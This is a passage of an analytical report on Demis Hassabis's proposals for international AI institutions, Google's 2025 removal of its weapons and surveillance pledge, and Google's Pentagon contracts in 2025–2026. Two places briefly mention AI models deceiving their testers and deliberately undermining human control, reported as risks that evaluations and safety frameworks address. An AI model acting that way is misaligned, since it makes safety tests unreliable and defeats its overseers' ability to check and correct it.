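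The more detailed plans avoid the problem by starting with friendly countries. Ho and colleagues expect governments such as those of the United States and Britain to lead the Safety Project at first, with broad membership to follow. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European institution founded by the countries of the European Economic Area with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Others could join later in tiers, which would protect sensitive technology. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* sketches a small coalition of companies and countries that grows steadily.

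A small founding group can decide quickly, but Ho and colleagues warn that it may find it harder to enlist other countries later. Petropoulos and colleagues also want the European plan to strengthen Europe's technology industry and reduce its dependence on others, aims that Hassabis did not mention. Their CERN would therefore compete with American companies as well as study how to make AI trustworthy. Politicians who support a "CERN for AI" may therefore want quite different institutions.

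### What inspectors would examine

Critics of the IAEA comparison object that AI is much harder to detect than uranium because a trained model is only a file of numbers, called weights.

Supporters reply that inspectors should look at how developers make a model, before it becomes a file that anyone can move. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, and Ho and colleagues note that a few countries dominate both the chip supply chain and the cloud-computing industry. An inspectorate could find out where the chips go, visit the large data centres, and use automated monitoring to check training runs without exposing confidential details. Ho and colleagues think this might make large AI projects easier to track.

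Locating a data centre would be easier than verifying its use. The same one can serve ordinary customers one month and train a new model the next, so inspectors would need to know what its chips were computing. Governments would worry that inspectors might pass secrets to their adversaries, or that other states were hiding projects elsewhere. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that negotiators had great difficulty agreeing on verification for the chemical weapons treaty and failed to agree on it for the biological weapons treaty.

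Falling costs would weaken the method further. The authors cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance drops about tenfold every two years. On that trend, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $10 million after two years and $1 million after four. An inspectorate could still watch the largest frontier projects, but many smaller developers would gain dangerous abilities that only a few companies had at first. Petropoulos and colleagues, writing soon after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, add that progress had come to depend less on imitating human data and more on later stages of training and on computation while a model is in use. Inspectors who looked only for giant initial training runs could miss some of that work.

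Hassabis's statements imply that someone would have to examine the models too. He told Perrigo that the world needed standards for how developers build AI systems, what goals they give those systems, and how people deploy and use them. Counting chips would not answer any of those questions. On the podcast, he said he wanted better tests for dangerous capabilities, and he put deception first because a model that can deceive its testers makes the other tests unreliable. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, because a uranium sample gives the same reading whether or not an inspector is present.

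An IAEA for AI would thus have to do at least two jobs, finding the computing power and testing the models. The first would need something like a customs and accounting service and the second a scientific laboratory, with different skills and different kinds of access. When Hassabis spoke of monitoring "unsafe projects", he did not say which job he meant or who would decide that a project was unsafe.

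### Access to private laboratories' work

CERN began by building machines that no European country could easily afford alone, but in AI, private companies already have the machines and the best models. Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, expects in an essay on a CERN for AI that a body focused on safety would not control the most capable systems and would depend on companies for information about their data, designs and engineering. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep this information secret. Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories had promised to open their models to selected researchers, but Chatham House thinks it is unclear how much such promises mean without legal requirements.

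Ho and colleagues offer a practical answer to part of this problem by pointing out that different kinds of research need different access. Researchers can often test a model for dangerous abilities remotely, by sending it requests, without having a copy. Those who study its internal workings need the weights, but they may be able to use an older, less sensitive model. The companies could therefore support a good deal of safety research without giving competitors their newest work. Chatham House also mentions aerospace, where manufacturers must share information to meet safety requirements, as a precedent for compelling AI companies to share theirs.

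None of this would be enough for a CERN for AGI. Its researchers would need the latest methods, the best engineers and vast numbers of chips, and they could hardly build the world's most advanced system from competitors' old models. Hassabis left open whether Google would contribute Gemini, its staff or its computing power, and whether governments should force companies to take part. A company that expects to win the race would be the most valuable member, but it also has the least to gain from pooling its work.

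Governments could try to build the laboratory without the companies, but it would be expensive. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that their European version would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. They also report that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone. They argue that the richest competitor does not always win, citing DeepSeek, which had done well with relatively few resources. If they are right and small projects can catch up with large ones, an inspectorate will have more trouble finding every project that matters.

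Members would also have to agree on who owned the results. On the podcast, Hassabis defended openness for the AI of the time but thought openness would become dangerous within two to four years, and he called releasing a model's weights "a one-way door". Ho and colleagues propose a compromise based on CERN's handling of intellectual property. The laboratory would publish what it learned about safety, while member states would jointly own other commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. This might satisfy governments, but a company would still be giving its rivals the work that made it valuable.

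### Control of a joint laboratory

If a CERN for AGI built AGI before anyone else, whoever controlled the laboratory would decide who could use the technology and for what. Companies might also capture the laboratory, because they would supply much of its expertise. Chatham House raises that risk even for a body that did only safety research.

Chatham House replies that CERN's constitution already guards against capture. Each state sends one delegate for its government and one for its scientists, and ordinary decisions need a simple majority of states, so no one country can run the organisation. It cites the Council's suspension of Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, as evidence that members can act against a state.

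CERN's Council, however, governs particle physics. The United States would probably not let a group of much smaller countries outvote it on the use of AGI, and giving it extra votes for its money and chips would concentrate power again. Petropoulos and colleagues add two independent boards of experts, one to check that the work fits the institution's mission and the other to review decisions on scaling and deployment. The boards would make abuse easier to notice, but they would only advise. The member states would keep ultimate control, so it would be up to them to stop any abuse.

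The better defence of a joint laboratory is that without one, a single company or government may reach AGI first and answer to far fewer people. Ho and colleagues suggest that a neutral coalition could moderate the concentration of power among rival states. Hassabis also seems to have seen the arrangement as temporary. He said on the podcast that he did not want a single system for everybody, and that once countries had built AGI safely, different people and countries would have their own versions. That would eventually spread power if the laboratory gave up its lead when the lead was worth most. The "technical UN" could have been given the job of enforcing this, but Hassabis did not describe its powers.

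### Military projects

The largest gap in the three-part proposal concerns military work. An "unsafe project" could mean one that might escape human control, one that produces weapons, or both. Under the first meaning, an army could still develop AI for combat as long as the system stayed under human control. Under the second, the inspectorate would need access to some of governments' most secret work.

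Ho and colleagues give the question a little more attention, suggesting that countries might restrict their development of military AI in return for membership of the Collaborative. They also say that the Collaborative might have to exclude states that are likely to use AI "in non-peaceful ways", or admit them only if they first accept the rules. They do not define those uses. Applied literally, the test would exclude the United States because of Project Maven alone, and would probably exclude most of the countries able to contribute much to a joint laboratory.

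A narrower rule could ban only particular military applications, such as the lethal autonomous weapons covered by the pledge that Hassabis signed in 2018. His three-part proposal did not mention such a ban, though it could have been one of the tasks of his IAEA for AI. Ho and colleagues expect states to be especially reluctant to join arms-control-style agreements, because each would fear that the others were secretly cheating.

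### Hassabis's doubts in Paris

Hassabis himself doubted that governments would agree to international rules. In the Axios interview he said that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep the technology safe, and that agreement among nations "seems to be very difficult for the world to do". In 2023 he had cited the slow response to climate change as a reason for governments to act sooner on AI, but in Paris he treated it as evidence that they might not act at all, and said that there seemed to be "less cooperation" than before. Two months later he told Perrigo that he did not expect collective action on climate to come quickly enough to make a meaningful difference.

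The summit gave him grounds for pessimism. According to an AFP report in Aletihad, 58 countries, including China and India, backed its call for closer coordination on AI governance. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative sector". Critics had already complained that the text contained no enforceable commitments, so China's signature is weak evidence that it would accept inspectors. The American refusal is more informative, because a government that would not sign an unenforceable statement was very unlikely to submit its leading companies to an international inspectorate.

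Axios reported that Hassabis had no specific plan for achieving the cooperation he wanted. He said only that governments, companies, academics and civil society would all have to come together, "hopefully, in time". He described three institutions he would like to see on a Paris stage that same week, but he had no plan for persuading Washington and Beijing to join them. In June 2025 he still said that any meaningful regulation needed international cooperation and that this looked "quite difficult". By July 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he was asking the United States to set up a watchdog itself.

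## Google's removal of its weapons and surveillance pledge in February 2025

On 4 February 2025, six days before Hassabis was at the Paris summit, Google replaced its AI Principles with a shorter version without the list of excluded applications. Hassabis and James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, announced the new version in a blog post that did not mention the removal. In interviews that February and April, Hassabis argued that Google still required every project's benefits to substantially outweigh its harms, as it always had. Google did apply that test in 2018, but alongside the fixed exclusions it had now removed.

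### The announcement

Most of Google's post, *Responsible AI*, covers other subjects. Manyika and Hassabis began with the company's annual report on responsible AI, then introduced a new version of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's internal procedures for dealing with dangerous abilities in its most capable models. The new version, introduced the same day Google dropped its limits on weapons, recommended tighter security against theft of the models and added measures against AI that deliberately undermines human control.

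Manyika and Hassabis gave several reasons for revising the Principles. AI had grown from a niche research topic into something nearly as common as the mobile phone, and the G7, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and individual democracies had published frameworks that companies could share. The two also cited global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They said companies and governments with these values should work together on AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security".

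They also said Google's work would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and that Google would assess in each case whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. It would also consider whether a project needed bespoke research or used widely available general-purpose technology. They listed national security among the fields that use AI, alongside fields such as transportation and energy.

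Journalists discovered the deletion by comparing versions of the Principles. The Washington Post noticed it first, according to Quartz. In *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, the Post's Tiku and De Vynck cited an Internet Archive copy showing that the four exclusions had still been online the previous Thursday. Bloomberg's Love, Solon and Alba (2025) relied on screenshots in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. A Google spokesperson declined to answer the Post's specific questions and referred the newspaper to the blog post. AFP got the same referral and noted in *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) that the blog post did not mention the old promises.

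Pichai's 2018 announcement stayed online with all four exclusions intact. Google added one line above it, saying it had "made updates" to its Principles and directing readers to the latest version. Google disclosed that the Principles were changing but left out the change that outsiders were most likely to care about.

### The old and new Principles compared

The table sets the main commitments in the 2018 Principles beside their nearest equivalents in the 2025 text.

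| Subject | 2018 Principles | 2025 Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | No technology likely to cause overall harm; where the risk is material, proceed only if benefits substantially outweigh it, with safety constraints | Develop and deploy AI where likely overall benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |
| Weapons | No AI whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury | No mention |
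| Surveillance | No AI for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No mention; a general commitment to promote privacy and security |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms to align with those principles |
| Human control | Appropriate human direction and control, with opportunities for feedback, explanation and appeal | Appropriate human oversight and feedback mechanisms |
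| Harmful uses | Limit them, judging likely uses by purpose, uniqueness, scale and Google's involvement | Design, testing, monitoring and safeguards to mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes |

In 2018 Google pledged not to build technologies whose purpose violated principles of international law and human rights. In 2025 it replaced this prohibition with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its AI with the user's goals, social responsibility and the same legal principles. Google did not explain what happens when these aims conflict, as they may when the user is an army.

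Google's continued reference to international law does not make up for the missing weapons clause, because the laws of war allow soldiers to kill enemy combatants and companies to make most of the weapons those soldiers use. The promise of human oversight does not replace the clause either, because Google did not specify who would oversee the systems or at what stage. An engineer who reviewed a targeting system's results every month would arguably be providing oversight, even if nobody approved the individual attacks. DeepMind's 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons was stricter on that point.

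The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new wording an "almost meaningless reference" to human rights. That is a little harsh, since Manyika and Hassabis made a firmer commitment in their post that Google's work would "stay consistent with" human rights principles, and critics can cite it. But critics who relied on the AI Principles themselves would have to show that Google's mechanisms were not "appropriate", which is much harder than showing that it had built a weapon.

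The web version of Google's new text, *Our AI Principles*, adds a paragraph on how the company applies them. Its governance process covers building a model, deploying it and monitoring it after launch. Staff look for risks through research, advice from outside experts and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They then measure the system against safety, privacy and security benchmarks. These are mostly checks on the model, so Google would learn little from them about a customer. An army could still use a model that had passed all of them to choose targets.

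### What Google could now do

Some accounts of the change exaggerated how strict the old rules had been. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* described the deleted section as a ban on military use, although Google sold cloud services to armed forces while the section was in force. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) described the old policy as excluding technology whose primary purpose was surveillance, but it excluded only surveillance outside accepted norms.

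The change is clearest for products built to injure people. Under the 2018 Principles, Google had to refuse to design a missile guidance system even if its reviewers were convinced that the missile would save lives, whereas now they could approve it. A rights group quoted by Computer Weekly listed mass surveillance, drones for "semi-automated signature strikes" and software that generates targets. Signature strikes are attacks on people whom an armed force targets for their behaviour without knowing who they are. The 2018 Principles clearly ruled out designing a drone for such strikes, but they were vague enough that a ban on mass surveillance or target-generating software depended on how Google interpreted them.

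Google had not announced that it would build any of these things, so Human Rights Watch's title went further than the evidence. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, was more careful, telling Bloomberg that Google would "probably" now work on deploying technology that can kill people directly. The new text allows that, but it doesn't show that Google was planning a weapon.

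### Reactions

Rights groups objected within two days. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher quoted in Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), said Google had set a "dangerous precedent". EPIC pointed to the timing, since President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on safe AI a few weeks earlier. AFP noted that the revocation had freed AI companies from government requirements such as sharing test results that showed serious risks.

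Human Rights Watch argued that voluntary guidelines are no substitute for law. It conceded that nobody could be sure how closely Google had followed the old Principles, but employees had at least been able to cite them when they objected to a project. The DeepMind staff who wrote to their leaders in May 2024 had cited them. Google also made the change without consulting its workforce, according to Alphabet Workers Union's *Statement from AWU-CWA Regarding Google Abandoning Its AI Ethics* (2025). The union's president, the Google engineer Parul Koul, complained that the company had dropped the commitment "without input from its employees or the broader public".

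Three US senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, wrote to Pichai on 19 February in a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025). They complained that the post had not mentioned the removal and asked him to answer seven questions by 7 March. They asked why Google had made the change, whether it was developing anything that could be considered a weapon, and how it would carry out its new promise of human oversight. They also asked whether it would consult workers, experts and affected communities before starting work that conflicted with the 2018 Principles.

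In April about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were trying to join the Communication Workers Union, according to Reuters' *DeepMind UK staff plan to unionise and challenge deals with Israel links* (2025), which relayed a Financial Times report. That was more than had signed the 2024 letter. They objected mainly to sales to defence groups with ties to the Israeli government, but Tech Edition's *DeepMind team in London seeks to unionise over AI concerns* reported that they were also upset about the deleted promise.

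Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who had worked on emerging technologies for the Pentagon, told Tiku and De Vynck that AI was increasingly important to the US military and that it "makes sense" for Google's policy to reflect this. He added that the government had worked with technology companies on using AI responsibly. Horowitz was defending cooperation with the armed forces, and the old Principles already allowed most of it.

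### Hassabis's argument from a more dangerous world

In his Axios interview at the Paris summit, Hassabis called for international rules and first defended the removal of the pledge. He defended it again in April, when TIME's Perrigo asked whether he had compromised on military use for the chance to build AGI. He answered, "No, I don't think so." His defence has four premises, some of which support the removal more strongly than others.

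He told Axios that "Western democratic values are under threat" and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely able to. In April he said the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take for granted that democratic values would prevail.

That is a reasonable description of 2025, but it does not explain the timing well. Russia had invaded Ukraine almost three years earlier, and Google had kept the exclusions throughout. Lilly Irani, a former Google employee who teaches at the University of California at San Diego, told the Post that Eric Schmidt, the company's former chief executive, had been warning for years that China might overtake the United States in AI.

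Late in 2024 OpenAI agreed to develop technology for the Pentagon with Anduril, a weapons maker, and Anthropic joined with the defence contractor Palantir to offer its models to US intelligence and defence agencies. Tiku and De Vynck point out that Google's restrictions had made it an outlier among the leading developers. Trump had taken office two weeks before Google dropped its pledge. Pichai had a prominent seat at the inauguration, and Google was among the companies and executives that gave million-dollar donations to it. Competition for government business and a new administration explain why Google acted that February better than a danger that had been growing for years, though none of this proves that Hassabis's reason was insincere.

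The premise also does not fully justify what Google did. It is a good reason to work with democratic governments, which Google was already doing. To justify dropping the weapons exclusion, Hassabis would have had to argue that democracies need Google in particular to build weapons for them. He did not make that argument, though someone could, perhaps by citing Ukraine's need for air defences. He told Axios that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though some countries were building them. A threat to democratic values is an even worse reason to drop a rule against surveillance that violates international norms. The new Principles also do not limit military work to democratic customers, an idea that appears only in the accompanying post.

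### The argument that capable models are widely available

Hassabis told Axios that there were now "tons of models", Chinese and Western, open and proprietary, and that much of the technology had become a commodity. In April he mentioned DeepSeek and Meta's downloadable Llama models, which he thought were "pretty good", though perhaps not quite as good as the best proprietary systems. He also thought that once a model is open, anyone can use it for anything. If an army can download a similar model, Google achieves little by refusing to sell it one.

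This is his strongest premise, because it describes a real change since 2018. But reviewers already had to consider availability under the old Principles. The argument is weakest for custom weapons, which the exclusions covered most clearly, because an army that can download Llama would still need Google to provide its engineers, secure data centres or best model.

This premise is also in some tension with the one about a dangerous world, because the easier it is for democracies to get a good model elsewhere, the less they need Google's help. Hassabis dealt with this by distinguishing commodity technology, which he thought Google could hardly keep from anyone, from bespoke work, which Google would do only where it was uniquely suited. This distinction is coherent, but the bespoke work still needs a separate justification.

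Some opponents of military work would not accept the commodity argument even for ordinary models. During the Maven protest, thousands of employees wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war". They objected to what their own company did, so the fact that somebody else would do the work did not address their objection. Readers who see nothing wrong with supplying a democratic country's army will not share that objection, but they also do not need the commodity argument to justify the work.

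### Cyber defence and biosecurity

Hassabis named cyber defence and biosecurity as areas for bespoke work. He said that DeepMind was the best in the world in these fields and had "a moral duty" to help. He told Axios that research might speed up defences so they stayed ahead of new attack methods.

This is the most appealing part of his defence, but it has little to do with the deletion. Pichai had named cybersecurity in 2018 as one of the areas in which Google would keep working with armed forces, and a system for detecting an engineered virus is not a weapon. The weapons exclusion would not have barred most tools for finding software flaws, because they are not mainly for injuring people. Defensive research can involve building the means of attack, since one way to prove that a flaw is dangerous is to exploit it. If Google was worried about such borderline cases, it could have written an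 exception for defensive research.

Hassabis described this work as a plan, and the Principles do not confine Google to it. Google's later agreement with the Pentagon went well beyond cyber defence and biosecurity. According to a critic quoted by Fortune (2026), Google accepted in that agreement that it could not veto uses.

### The benefit-against-harm test

Hassabis told Perrigo that the fundamental thing about the Principles had "always been" to weigh benefits thoughtfully against harms. He said the benefits had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm, which he called a high bar.

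He is right that the test is old. Google's first objective in 2018 was to proceed where it believed that the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides", and the exclusion on overall harm contained a similar test. But Google introduced the exclusions with the words "in addition to the above objectives", so a project had to pass the test and also avoid weapons, surveillance outside accepted norms and unlawful purposes. By keeping the test and dropping the exclusions, Google allowed itself to pursue projects in those areas that it considered beneficial on balance. For example, reviewers who believed that a targeting system would shorten a war and save more lives than it took could not have approved it on that basis in 2018, but under the new text their belief is a reason to build it.

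How strict the test is depends on who weighs the benefits against the risks and what they know. Google did not explain whose benefits count or how to compare a country's security with the lives of people on the other side. Hassabis told Axios that he was "very comfortable" that Google had the right committees and senior people for such decisions. Outsiders do not see the committees' estimates, so they have to rely on his assurance.

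Google's own advice to the US government on AI policy gives reason to doubt those estimates. In *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), sent five weeks after the Principles changed, Google wrote that the original developer of a model often has "little to no visibility or control" over how the organisation deploying it uses it, and that developers should not bear responsibility for misuse by customers. If so, Google is partly guessing when it weighs the harms of a sale, and it would have even less information about use on a classified military network. A ban on designing weapons requires much less information, because a company usually knows what it is designing.

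### "Nothing's changed about our principles"

In the TIME interview, shortly after acknowledging that "we've updated things recently", Hassabis said, "Nothing's changed about our principles." This is false as a statement about the text, because the 2025 version contains no equivalent of the weapons and surveillance exclusions. He also said that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there". The 2025 version does keep those words, but it drops the related prohibition.

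Hassabis may have meant the values behind the text. He had told Axios that Google's values and intent had not changed and that "we're the same people who we were yesterday". That could well be true, but other people cannot inspect a company's values, which is one reason companies publish principles. After Google signed its Pentagon agreement in 2026, he still insisted that the principles "haven't changed", according to Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind*.

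Critics can also object that weighing each case as it comes is not a commitment. A company commits itself so that it will keep to a decision even when it later wants to make an exception, for instance because a contract is large or a government is pressing it. If it weighs each case afresh, it can count those same pressures as benefits. Breaches also become very hard to prove. If Google had designed a missile guidance system in 2020, a journalist could have shown that it had broken its Principles. To prove a breach now, the journalist would need to show that Google did not expect the benefits to outweigh the harms.

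The best reply is that the 2018 exclusions were not much of a commitment either. Google alone interpreted them, had warned that the list "may evolve", and removed it without consulting its employees. On this view, Google replaced a promise it could drop at any time with a more honest account of how it makes decisions. Irani criticised the change, but her comments give this reply some support. She said that the US state had "routinely broken" the limits of international law that Google had also claimed to respect in its original Principles, and that the episode was a reminder of "the emptiness of Google's promises".

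The reply is right that the exclusions could not stop Google from changing its mind, but they forced it to do so in public. Google had to break or withdraw a published promise before building a weapon, and the press noticed the withdrawal the same day. That warning was useful to employees and legislators, although Google went ahead despite their protests. Under the new Principles, Google can accept a weapons contract without changing its published policy. Fortune reported that in May 2026, DeepMind staff in London were still asking Google to restore the pledge.

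### Cooperation with whom

When Perrigo asked what kept him up at night, Hassabis named "this question of international standards and cooperation" between countries, companies and researchers as AGI approached. He thought AGI was perhaps five to ten years away and was not sure society was ready. Earlier in the interview, he had called Google's cyber and biosecurity work "very important for the West".

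A person can consistently hold both views. The United States and the Soviet Union joined the IAEA while building nuclear weapons. But Hassabis wanted cooperation that included the West's rivals, and in these answers he did not say how his laboratory's work for one side's armed forces might affect the other side's willingness to join.

In the February post, Manyika and Hassabis wanted cooperation among a smaller group, made up of companies, governments and organisations "sharing these values", which they had listed as freedom, equality and respect for human rights. China would be an unlikely member of that group, although Hassabis told Axios in Paris a few days later that rules for AI work only if most nations agree to them.

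### Google's advice on the US AI Action Plan

Google went further in its March submission than in the February post. The Trump administration had asked for advice on a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and Google welcomed that goal. It also approvingly quoted Vice President Vance's call at the Paris summit to "catch lightning in a bottle".

Google wanted the US government to develop its own ability to test the most capable models for risks in areas where the government has special expertise, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department and its standards agency, NIST, could create voluntary evaluations. The United States would then work with "aligned countries" on international standards, including shared thresholds for unacceptable risk.

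The main international proposal was a norm of "home government" testing. A company whose model had abilities critical to national security would work with its own government on a narrow set of scientific tests. Other countries would recognise the results and let the company sell the model without testing it again. Google summed this up as "test once, run everywhere". Britain or Japan, for example, could accept the US government's test results for a Gemini model.

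The most important difference between Google's plan and the IAEA is that no outsider would check the governments. Each government would vouch for its own companies, whereas IAEA inspectors check what a government reports about its own nuclear material. Even the aviation body ICAO, a looser model that Ho and colleagues had considered, reviews how countries regulate air safety. Home-government testing would also be least useful between the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, because neither would readily accept the other government's assurances about its own country's models.

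Google also opposed some of the powers an inspectorate would need. It wrote that governments should "generally not impose regulatory checkpoints" on the development of underlying models. Allowing inspectors to visit a data centre and examine a training run would be a checkpoint on almost any definition. "Generally" allows for exceptions, but Google did not propose one for AGI, even though it cited progress towards AGI as a reason for new federal action. It also wrote that the United States should resist disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets or compromise national security, and in its summary of the submission it recommended "combatting restrictive foreign AI barriers".

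After dropping its own exclusions, Google asked for the government's existing guidelines on military use to be kept. These restricted some uses of AI in national security and required agencies to catalogue and monitor others. The request fits the view that elected governments should decide how armies use AI, but the administration that buys the models can also rewrite the guidelines. Google had a commercial interest as well, and in the same document it asked for faster approval of cloud and AI products across government, including the defence and intelligence agencies.

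None of the February post, the new Principles or the March submission proposes an international body with powers of inspection. Google does not appear to have endorsed one as a company elsewhere, although Hassabis was calling for an IAEA for AI in the spring of 2025. In the Principles, Google came closest by promising to engage with governments and civil society on problems that no "single stakeholder" can solve. Its silence on inspection would mean little by itself, because an administration that had just refused to sign the non-binding Paris statement was unlikely to welcome a proposal to admit foreign inspectors. But Google also recommended a system in which governments would test only their own companies.

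## Google's work for the Pentagon, 2025 to 2026

Four months after asking the US government to approve AI products faster for defence agencies, Google won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Over the next ten months it made Gemini available to the department's roughly three million staff and then agreed to supply it for classified work. The Pentagon announced most of these steps, and The Intercept obtained paperwork for the first contract by suing. The public knows the wording of the classified agreement only from leaks.

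### The July 2025 award

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Each contract allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million but did not commit it to spending that much (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question. Doug Matty, who ran the office, expected to use commercial AI in the "warfighting domain" as well as in intelligence, business and information systems.

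In its own announcement, Google promised to help the Pentagon "address defense challenges" and become more efficient. The contract records are more explicit. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) describes more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Each company agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four contracts also provided for two-way "information sharing", so the companies were doing more than selling finished software.

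Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge research fellow who studies AI in military conflict, told Biddle that engineers were working with the Pentagon on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". Her description goes further than the stated purpose, which would cover planning fuel deliveries as well as picking targets and so does not by itself show that Google built a targeting system.

Google could perhaps have signed the same contract under its 2018 exclusions, because a prototype that helps officers make decisions is not necessarily a weapon. Its reviewers would have had to check each prototype against the weapons clause, but by July 2025 they only had to weigh benefits against harms.

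### Gemini on GenAI.mil

On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon, which by then also called itself the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. The War Department (2025) introduced Google's Gemini for Government as the first of several frontier systems it would offer there. Google Cloud (2025) said the service was for unclassified work and that three million civilian and military personnel could use it. The service was authorised for Impact Level 5, which DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) describes as the Pentagon's highest security grade for sensitive but unclassified information.

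Google Cloud's examples of how staff would use the software were summarising policy handbooks and drafting emails. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo to personnel similarly mentioned documents and research, according to Arroyo's *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (2025). But Bloomberg's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025) reports that in a video the same day, Hegseth said "the future of American warfare is here" and that the software would help the military analyse video and imagery quickly.

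Google had left Project Maven in 2018 because its employees objected to analysing drone footage. Hegseth did not say that the footage would come from drones or that anyone would use the results to choose targets, and the platform's restriction to unclassified material ruled out much of that work. Still, using a general-purpose model for such work would not require rebuilding it.

In March 2026 Google added a tool that let staff build their own AI agents for unclassified tasks (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*). By 1 May more than 1.3 million people had used the Pentagon's AI platform, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) gives 1.5 million daily users in mid-June. That looks high, given that the total number of people who had ever used the platform was just over 1.3 million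 six weeks earlier, but either figure is a large share of the department. xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT did not join Gemini on the platform until 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that gave its undersecretary for research and engineering 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Defense One, 2026). Under such terms the government may use a model for anything the law allows, and the supplier adds no binding limits. Defense One interpreted this to mean that AI would have to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general.

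The strategy also provided for about three million personnel to use frontier models "at multiple classification levels", according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Google, whose models were on the unclassified platform, could expand under the strategy, but only if it accepted the new contract language. The order bound Pentagon officials, not suppliers, so Google remained free to refuse. But the language was to go into all AI contracts, and a company that refused it could eventually lose its unclassified work as well.

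### The January 2026 staff meeting

The same month, Google DeepMind's leaders discussed defence work at a staff meeting. Business Insider obtained a recording and reported on it on 20 March. According to a summary in Claw Times, Hassabis said that he was "very comfortable" with the company's approach and that it was "incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments". Tom Lue, the laboratory's vice president of global affairs, said it had a "robust process" for checking defence partnerships against the AI Principles. He said the main test was whether the benefits "substantially exceed the risks".

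Either Hassabis or Lue also said that Google was "leaning more" into national-security work. Claw Times attributes the phrase to Hassabis, but TechSpot attributes it to Lue, so it is weak evidence of what Hassabis wanted. TechSpot also reports that Hassabis named cybersecurity and biosecurity as areas in which it made sense to support elected governments.

Hassabis had used the same words to Axios in February 2025. He repeated them in January 2026, about three months before Google signed the classified agreement, so he was not endorsing its terms, but his argument was broad enough to cover them. Working only with elected governments does not limit what those governments do, and one of them may want the lethal autonomous weapons that Hassabis says he opposes.

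### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic was the first of these companies whose models were used in classified military work, through its partnership with Palantir. Its contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove these limits, and the company refused. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the US government normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and ordered a six-month phase-out of its models.

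On 27 February Hegseth also told the Pentagon to bar its contractors and their partners from doing business with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). He later narrowed that order. Anthropic sued on 9 March. One federal judge called the designation illegal retaliation, but in April another court refused to lift it. By September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

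Google's management could see from this that a company refusing the Pentagon's terms might lose much more than one contract, and that one supplier's refusal had not changed those terms. OpenAI announced a classified agreement on the day of Hegseth's order, and xAI also signed one.

Google had some bargaining power because the Pentagon wanted several suppliers. Emil Michael, the undersecretary responsible for the new contract language, later told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". In mid-April the press reported that Google was seeking contract terms to prevent misuse, according to the OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026).

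Google's decision also weakened Anthropic's position. In a letter to Hegseth that July, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the new agreements would push Anthropic to give in. Warren (2026) concluded that the Pentagon seemed to be using its talks with other suppliers to pressure Anthropic. Google was meanwhile investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

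### The classified agreement

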